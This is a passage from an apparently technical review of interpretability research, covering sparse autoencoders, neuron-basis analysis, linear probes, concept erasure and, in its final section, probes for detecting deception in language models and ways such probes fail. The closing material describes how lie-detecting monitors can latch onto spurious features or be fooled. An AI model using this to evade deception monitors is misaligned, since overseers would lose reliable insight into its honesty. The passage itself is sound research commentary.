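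Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlations do add difficulty, but this test is already unusually hard because it has so few dimensions for the features to be recovered. The compressed-sensing quantity k log(m/k), for k active features out of m, is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. If a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features with 160 active at a time, the quantity would be 981, well below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs.

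### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when part of it cannot learn. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Alongside each one they trained three null baselines, versions in which random values replace something the SAE would normally learn:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every latent's direction at a random value, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
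- The *frozen encoder* fixes at random what each latent responds to, while training adjusts its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets a latent's direction move, but only while its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

The best baseline came close to the ordinary SAE on three standard measures. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

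For the interpretability score, one language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. A second model uses the description to pick out the activating texts from a set of 50 activating and 50 random texts. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best tracks a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how accurately it predicts that concept. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both tests. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages the success rates on the fact that should change and the facts that should not.

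No single baseline produced all the close results, as the scores for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma show.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matches the ordinary SAE on causal editing, but it is the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10^−315. But their calculation is for latents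 that match a feature exactly, and an edit may work with a latent that points only partly towards the feature.

The fully frozen decoder, a stricter test, scores only 0.55 on causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail on the target fact and preserve all the others. Measured from 0.5, the ordinary SAE has a clear advantage on this layer. But on the other Gemma layer and on Llama, ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so there was almost no success for a baseline to match.

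The interpretability scores also depend on which part of the autoencoder is random. In both decoder baselines, the encoder learns when each latent should activate, and the score is based only on the texts that activate the latent. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore distinguishes learned activation patterns from random ones to some extent, but it provides little evidence about whether the latents' directions are right.

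Sparse probing is the weakest of the three measures. It uses the best latent out of tens of thousands, and among that many random directions, some will track almost any concept by chance. Across all layers and designs, with three training runs each, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance. Training improves an SAE, but it raises the sparse probing score so little that a good score is poor evidence that the SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment of SAEs.

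TopK's baselines also did well on Gemma, and the paper concludes from this that TopK's success with planted features was an artifact of the simplified data. This doesn't follow, because if the metrics can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

### Random networks and false discoveries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights and got latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. For instance, the same word produces similar activations wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a real pattern in the activations that doesn't come from training. A latent for a word in a trained model may also reflect the structure of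 the input rather than anything the model learned.

Some latents may still be meaningful despite these results. A metric that gives good and bad latents similar scores can't distinguish them, so evidence for a particular latent has to come from tests of that latent.

Enkhbayar (2025) tried to provide such a test in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using a statistical method called knockoffs. The method creates a synthetic copy of each latent without using the labels, and the copy has the same correlations with the other latents as the original. The method then selects the latents that predict the label clearly better than their copies. The number of copies that predict the label better than their originals indicates how many selections are likely to be mistakes. Among 512 very active latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model, the method selected 129 as relevant to the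 sentiment of a text, with a target of at most 10 percent false discoveries.

This evidence doesn't show that the other 383 latents are spurious, because they may represent things unrelated to sentiment. The 10 percent guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximates it with a Gaussian, which fits poorly because most of the latents' values are zero.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

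Three papers from 2025 tested whether SAEs are useful, which can be measured without knowing the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents for 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful concepts ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. SAEs outperformed standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

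*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts in Gemma models and steering the models towards them. Prompting was best for steering, and simple methods, such as taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, were best for detection. SAEs weren't competitive on either task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and their team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

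Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from the long-term aim of decomposing models completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). The update's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehavior and a concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These are reasons for urgency and aren't further evidence against SAEs.

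An SAE can lose these comparisons even if its features are correct. A method that learns from labeled examples can search for exactly the direction that separates them, while an SAE learns its latents without those labels and loses some information in reconstruction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state the practical conclusion in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The comparisons do remove the argument that SAE features must be real because they are so useful.

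### The theory of atomic features

Separate training runs often produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, and only about 30 percent of the latents matched. If the network has one true set of features, at least one of those SAEs must have missed much of it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation in which a true set of features still exists. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" features, and that the features' directions satisfy one half of the restricted isometry property, meaning that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to canceling out. They prove three theorems and have checked the proofs by computer.

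According to the first theorem, the atomic dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active features, and one with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur somewhere, in freely varying strengths. It therefore does not cover hierarchies, in which a "labrador" feature never appears without "dog".

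The second theorem concerns SAEs that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or on the total number of features. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it recovers a longer list of features, starting with the most common. This requires a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, the right value of K, and data in which each feature is sometimes active without each of the others.

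The third theorem allows a parent feature that is active whenever one of its two children is. A large enough dictionary then has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, each activating when its feature does, although the latents' directions may differ from the true ones. The earlier result that absorption lowers the loss used a different objective. The objective here permits K active latents and does not reward using fewer. The strengths of parent and child also vary separately, so one merged direction can't reproduce every mixture of the two.

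The second theorem gives an extremely weak guarantee. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the theorem covers a number of features proportional to √m, and √m is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The constant weakens the guarantee much further. A central step of the proof works only if the squared reconstruction error on a given set of active features is below a threshold δ. With K = 32, the smallest value in the experiments, the formula for δ gives less than 10^−3000. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight and that SAEs recover many more features in their simulations. So for SAEs of realistic size, the theorem suggests what to look for, but support for the theory has to come from experiments.

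The experiments used TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines use to compare texts. The experiments tested three predictions.

The first prediction was that features in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 73 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents for Gemini, and 69 percent for Nemotron, had a match in all five larger SAEs. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they activate instead gave 60 and 66 percent. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

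The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share features. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched, even when one SAE was trained only on datasets built from Wikipedia and the other was trained on none of them. For principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, the median share that matched was 1 percent and the maximum was 15 percent.

The third prediction was that parent features lost to splitting should return as SAEs grow. This happened with the feature for words starting with "a" in Gemini's embeddings. At 512 latents, one latent activated on at least 88 percent of the test words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still activated on all the "ah" words but on only 24 percent of the "ab" words, which now had their own latent. At 131,072 latents, a latent for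 "a" again activated on at least 93 percent of each group, alongside separate latents for the two-letter beginnings. This drop and recovery disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so the main cause of splitting may be too tight a limit on active latents.

### How far the theory answers the negative results

The theory accounts well for the test in which the planted features had unequal frequencies. SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is the order the second theorem predicts. The theory doesn't account for the test with equal frequencies. The dictionary was as large as the set of features, so T(m) was zero and a near-optimal SAE should have found every feature, but three of the four designs found almost none. Their reconstruction error was about a third of the variance, while the true dictionary with an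 ideal encoder would have had almost no error, so they didn't meet the theorem's optimization condition. Peng and colleagues used only TopK, the one design that passed this test, and their results may not carry over to the others.

To measure disagreement between seeds, they retrained three of their Gemini SAEs. Between seeds, 92 percent of directions matched with 512 latents, 87 percent with 4,096, and only 54 percent with 32,768. The share of matching directions falls as the SAE gets larger, but their number rises from 470 to about 17,900. This would be expected if each SAE finds a common core and fills its remaining latents with rarer features or mixtures. It also means that a latent picked at random from the largest SAE has little better than an even chance of reappearing after retraining.

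Peng and colleagues did not compare their SAEs with frozen baselines, but a soft-frozen decoder would probably fail their test. Suppose two latents start from unrelated random directions, each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its own start, and both turn as far as they can towards the same feature. The cosine between them is then 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed for a match. The SAEs in these experiments must have moved much further from their random starting points. Agreement between seeds is therefore a better test of whether an SAE has learned its directions than the metrics on which frozen baselines did almost as well as trained SAEs.

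Random networks are a harder problem for the theory because stable latents show only that the activations have a stable structure, which could come from the texts rather than from anything the model learned. At the largest size, about 11,000 latents, or 8 percent, activated on the same inputs in both embedding models, including latents for mechanical bearings and for trade tariffs. Peng and colleagues suggest that models converge on shared concepts, but both SAEs were trained on the same 89 million texts. Repeating the experiments on an embedding model with random weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

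The experiments also do not show whether the theory holds inside a language model that generates text, where the negative results arose. Peng and colleagues name this as the next step. Whether a latent persists does not affect the practical comparisons, because a real, stable latent can still detect harmful requests less well than a probe.

### The return to neurons

Researchers can also respond to these results by studying the network's own neurons, the hidden units inside each layer, instead of learning a dictionary. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. These vectors form a dictionary. Researchers can read it directly from the weights and compute the activations exactly, so they need neither a surrogate objective nor a recovery theorem.

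Researchers had turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network activated on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged that view by showing that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argued that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 percent have two related functions.

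The essay attributes many apparent mixtures to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90 percent a rough figure from preliminary audits, which depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

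Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word to a few specialized groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is weak evidence, because the task resembles the interpretability score on which soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons have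 several unrelated roles.

Results from one model may not generalize. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed grows about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, an explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

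*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The texts that activate this neuron appear unrelated, but its effect on the output is simple. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different ones on different occasions. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to it.

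In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers ran practical tests on neurons like those that SAEs had failed. Neurons chosen without labeled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

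## Does a linear probe show what a network represents?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes questions from statements. The researcher runs labeled sentences through the model, records the activation vector h for each one, and uses logistic regression to fit a linear probe with weights w and a constant b. The probe predicts "question" when w·h + b is positive. The loss is convex in w and b, so the optimization condition is met.

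A probe's high accuracy on its training data means very little, because a probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions can usually fit any labels for 1,000 examples. High accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution does show that a linear function of the activations predicts the property. It doesn't show that the network stores the property as a direction, that the network uses the property to produce its output, or that the probe will work on other kinds of input, though researchers often want to draw these conclusions. A safety monitor that only has to raise an alarm doesn't need the first two to be true, but it depends heavily on the third.

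### The linear representation hypothesis

Inferring from a successful probe that a network stores a feature as a direction usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which stated that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses has a direction, and the weak version that some do. Researchers have found such directions for the sentiment of a review, the latitude and longitude of places, and a model's tendency to refuse requests. Adding one of these directions to the activations often changes the output in the expected way.

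There are also theoretical reasons to expect linear structure. A language model's last layer scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a vector for that word. If the properties of a text affect these scores additively, the model can produce the scores by making its activations a linear function of the properties. The theorem by Zhou and Klindt discussed earlier makes this precise, assuming that the layer has enough dimensions and that an invertible function turns the underlying variables into the input, so that no information about them is lost.

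Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relax the assumption of invertibility. They treat concepts such as topic and sentiment as discrete variables and prove that, for a text x, the last layer's activations are approximately

A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets contain the log probability of every combination c of concept values. The text and its next word must almost determine the concepts. There must also be a varied enough set of next words whose output vectors span the whole space, although replacing one of these words with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. Finally, training must reach the true distribution of next words.

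With 30 yes-or-no concepts, the list in brackets has more than a billion entries, which the matrix A compresses into a few thousand activations. The equation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can recover each concept. The theory also covers only the last layer, while Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one study of a 28-layer model, probes for properties such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Why linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers is an open problem.

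### Linear storage and linear reading

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation vector is close to that feature's strength. The two claims are not equivalent, though researchers have often treated them as if they were.

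Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the network adds (1, 0) to its activations when a text is about cats and (0.6, 0.8) when it is happy. The probe vector (1, −0.75) reads the cat feature perfectly, because its dot product with the cat vector is 1 and with the happy vector is 0. Similarly, (0, 1.25) reads happiness. But the cat probe points in a different direction from the cat vector. Adding the probe vector to the activations to make a text more about cats would raise the cat reading by 1.56, but would also lower the happiness reading by 0.94.

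The difference can be much larger. Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which every feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to its storage vector, yet the probes still work. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two vectors must point in nearly the same direction.

When there are more features than dimensions, the probes can't avoid all interference. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k features are active and their overlaps with a probe all have the same sign, the total error is about k/√d, so d must grow with k² to keep the error small. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough to read m features linearly, and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. A nonlinear method, such as the L1 minimization used in compressed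 sensing, needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

The table compares these formulas for 100 million features, which is enough for the lower bound to apply in both rows. It uses natural logarithms and ignores the constants.

| Active features (k) | Nonlinear reading | Linear reading, lower bound | Linear reading, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 161 | 700 | 1,842 |
| 100 | 1,382 | 30,000 | 184,207 |

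By the upper bound, when 10 features are active, linear reading needs 11 times as many dimensions as nonlinear reading, and when 100 are active, it needs 133 times as many. These ratios show how the requirements grow, but they leave out constant factors, so they don't give the width a real layer needs. In the construction behind the upper bound, for example, the constant is about 16 if each reading may be off by 0.5. The lower bound also holds when features are either on or off and the probe only has to tell which, so it covers logistic probes. It still holds if the probe's output is passed through a ReLU.

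Both bounds require the probes to work for every combination of k features. A reply, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026), instead calculates how many dimensions suffice for one fixed set of active features when the directions are random. The interference then mostly cancels, leaving about √(k/d), so the number of dimensions that suffices grows with k log m. For 100 active features out of 100 million, with no noise, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of exceeding it, Vompa's formula gives about 19,000 dimensions, while the worst-case construction needs about 2.9 million.

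Vompa's figure is the better guide to typical inputs if the network's directions behave like random ones. The directions of features that often occur together may not. For example, "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps a probe when both are present but makes "Christmas in July" harder for it to read. The worst-case bound matters more if someone is searching for inputs that fool a probe.

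### Probes on untrained networks and random labels

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A wide layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth quantity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed in a simulation with two underlying variables that a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the random network had about 100 hidden units.

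The researchers then tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on computer-generated scenes. Probes on its activations explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions of people and animals. Probes on an untrained copy explained 33 percent, or 66 percent when the researchers tuned the strength of the probe's penalty. Training clearly added information, especially about the small animals, but much of the probe's success didn't depend on training.

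Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, from the positions to the activations. The positions explained 18 percent of the variance in the trained model's activations and 2 percent in the untrained model's. They conclude that the trained model falls well short of a "linear world model", in which the chosen variables account for most of the variance. This standard is far stricter than the linear representation hypothesis, since in a model that stores thousands of features as directions, any twelve of them would account for only a small share of the variance. They acknowledge that their measure undercounts such features. The reverse test is more useful for comparing a trained network with an untrained one than for deciding whether a particular feature has a direction.

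Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined what the probe itself can learn. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

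| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal. When Hewitt and Liang limited its weight matrix to rank 10, accuracy on random tags fell to 64.0 percent, while accuracy on parts of speech stayed at 97.0 percent. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower, perhaps because the probe can identify the word more easily from first-layer activations.

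Control accuracy depends on how easily the activations reveal the word as well as on the probe's ability to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a control task that used the same logistic probe on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The probe's accuracy on random tags was 49 percent on GPT-2 and 36 percent on the copy. Selectivity therefore works best for comparing different probes on the same activations, because a comparison between layers or models mixes the two effects.

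### Circles, spirals and board colors

Some features don't have a single direction. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several other language models store numbers on a spiral. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, can store a word's position in concentric layers.

A linear probe can identify a value perfectly without revealing that the model represents the values on a circle. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. This is one feature with two dimensions, in which moving forward by a day is a rotation. If the direction of Monday is used as a probe, the reading is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday every time. Probes for the other six days would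 work equally well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has seven separate features.

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was reached 99 percent. The current player's color flips with every move, so working out a piece's color from its owner also requires knowing whose turn it is. If the network adds one vector for the owner and another for the turn, the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram. Black pieces occupy two opposite corners and white pieces the other two, so no straight line separates them.

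These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis but not the weak one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It can also hold for some facts but not for similar ones. In experiments that Lee and colleagues review, a linear map took a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Pairs that appeared together often in the training data were more likely to have a linear relation.

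### Erasing a property

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the output changes. Amnesic probing does this with the probe's own direction w, replacing the activations h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing a probe's direction can leave much of the property in place. In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction of the cat probe turns the cat vector (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the happy vector. The old probe no longer detects cats, but texts about cats now look happier, and a new probe could use that difference to detect them. Some methods therefore repeatedly fit a new probe and remove its direction.

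*LEACE* (2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for complete linear erasure, which means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. The condition is that every class has the same mean activation vector. Equal means are sufficient because a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score, and a linear predictor's average score is its score at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, giving every input the score of that mean therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. Equal means are also necessary because, if the means differ, a small step from the best constant prediction along the difference lowers the logistic loss.

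The paper also derives a formula for the smallest linear edit that makes the means equal. The edit rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part correlated with the property, and then undoes the rescaling. In the example, if cats and happiness occur independently, the edit removes all variation due to cats and leaves happiness unchanged.

The theorem concerns convex losses, so a linear classifier can still make fewer errors than a constant one when the class means are equal. Suppose a layer has one dimension and half of all inputs have some property. The activation is 1 for 90 percent of inputs with the property and −9 for the rest. For inputs without it, the activation is −1 in 90 percent of cases and 9 in the rest. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can't detect the property, but a classifier that predicts it whenever the activation is positive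 is right 90 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a related warning about the area under the ROC curve, which equals 0.81 in this example. As with the three-point dataset in the first section, logistic loss gives too much weight to a few large mistakes, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

A nonlinear probe may recover even more. If the four combinations in the Othello example are equally common, black and white pieces have the same mean activations, so linear erasure removes nothing, but a small network can still recover the color exactly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may recover an erased property too. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, and justifies linear methods with evidence that networks encode features linearly. To that extent, the test relies on the same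 hypothesis as the linear probe.

The edit's effect on behavior is also hard to interpret. The output may change because the edit removed other information along with the property, or stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test called activation patching, which takes the part of the activations that the probe reads and copies it from one input to another. If the second output changes to match the property of the first input, the network can use that part of the activations. This doesn't explain the mechanism, because a patch can affect the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

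### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, as researchers usually state it, cannot be refuted. The weak version says only that some features have directions, so its defenders can reply to any counterexample that it isn't one of those features. Many papers also cite the hypothesis to justify using linear methods on features and layers where nobody has tested it. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022.

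One proposed definition requires researchers to specify the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of inputs, a loss and the maximum acceptable value of that loss. The feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the layer's activations predicts it with a loss no higher than that maximum. Under a separate condition, the model uses the representation only if a specified change to it changes the output in the corresponding way.

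This definition makes individual claims testable and separates decoding from use. But its condition for representation is what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility, with average error instead of worst-case error. A wide enough random network would meet this condition for any smooth property, and the seven probes for days on a circle would meet it too. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the network stores the property as a direction. Researchers would still need to compare the network with an untrained one and look for alternatives such as circles.

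### New inputs

The definition names a distribution, so a claim about one set of inputs implies nothing about another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with the same layouts in two styles, an underwater world and a Western town, and tested each probe on the style it wasn't trained on. Within one style, probes on DINOv3 explained 82 percent of the variance in positions. On the other style, their raw predictions were much worse than always guessing the average. After the researchers adjusted the average and scale for the new style, the probes explained 16 percent of the variance in one direction and 31 percent in the other. Some of the position information carried over, but using it required data from the new style.

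Superposition can make a probe fail even when the network stores every feature in the same way as before. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear boundary between concepts may not stay linear when the network compresses them into fewer dimensions. Suppose three on-or-off features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only one is active at a time in the training data. A probe for the third feature can add the two coordinates and check whether the sum is above 1.2. It makes no mistakes on these data, because the sums are 1, 1 and 1.42.

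If the first two features then occur together, the activation vector is (1, 1) and the probe wrongly detects the third feature. Changing the probe's threshold or direction wouldn't solve the problem, because the point (0.71, 0.71) lies inside the square formed by the four cases without the third feature, and no line can separate it from all of them. A nonlinear probe could still classify every case correctly, since all eight combinations of features give different vectors. Testing on held-out examples with only one active feature each would not have revealed the problem.

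## Do probes for truth and deception work on new kinds of data?

Developers can train a probe to detect lies using lies they told a language model to tell, but they need it to catch lies that nobody asked for. This makes deception a demanding case of the transfer condition. A fair test is to train the probe on one kind of data, freeze it, and score it on another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that only the frozen probe's score measures transfer. Refitting the probe to the new data would show only that the information is still there.

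Most scores in this section are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so a value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but scores honest answers higher than lies.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels written by people contain mistakes, and people can't write them for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early attempt to avoid labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

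CCS turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts each group's average, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then assigns the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference rewards consistency, and the other term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, which means "yes". A probe that gets every answer backwards can reach the same minimum loss, so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe, original or reversed, was more accurate.

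Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained on labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. With UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

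*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is consistent in this way, contrary to the method's assumption that few features other than truth are. Let h be any such feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the other term is also 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's final answer is h.

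A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions leaves a symmetric version of the loss unchanged. The set can be chosen so that the new probe's answers follow any pattern.

Farquhar and colleagues note that such probes exist in principle, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. The loss does not favor truth, so the outcome depends on which features a linear probe finds most easily. In one experiment with the language model Chinchilla, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many CCS runs identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS learned that opinion.

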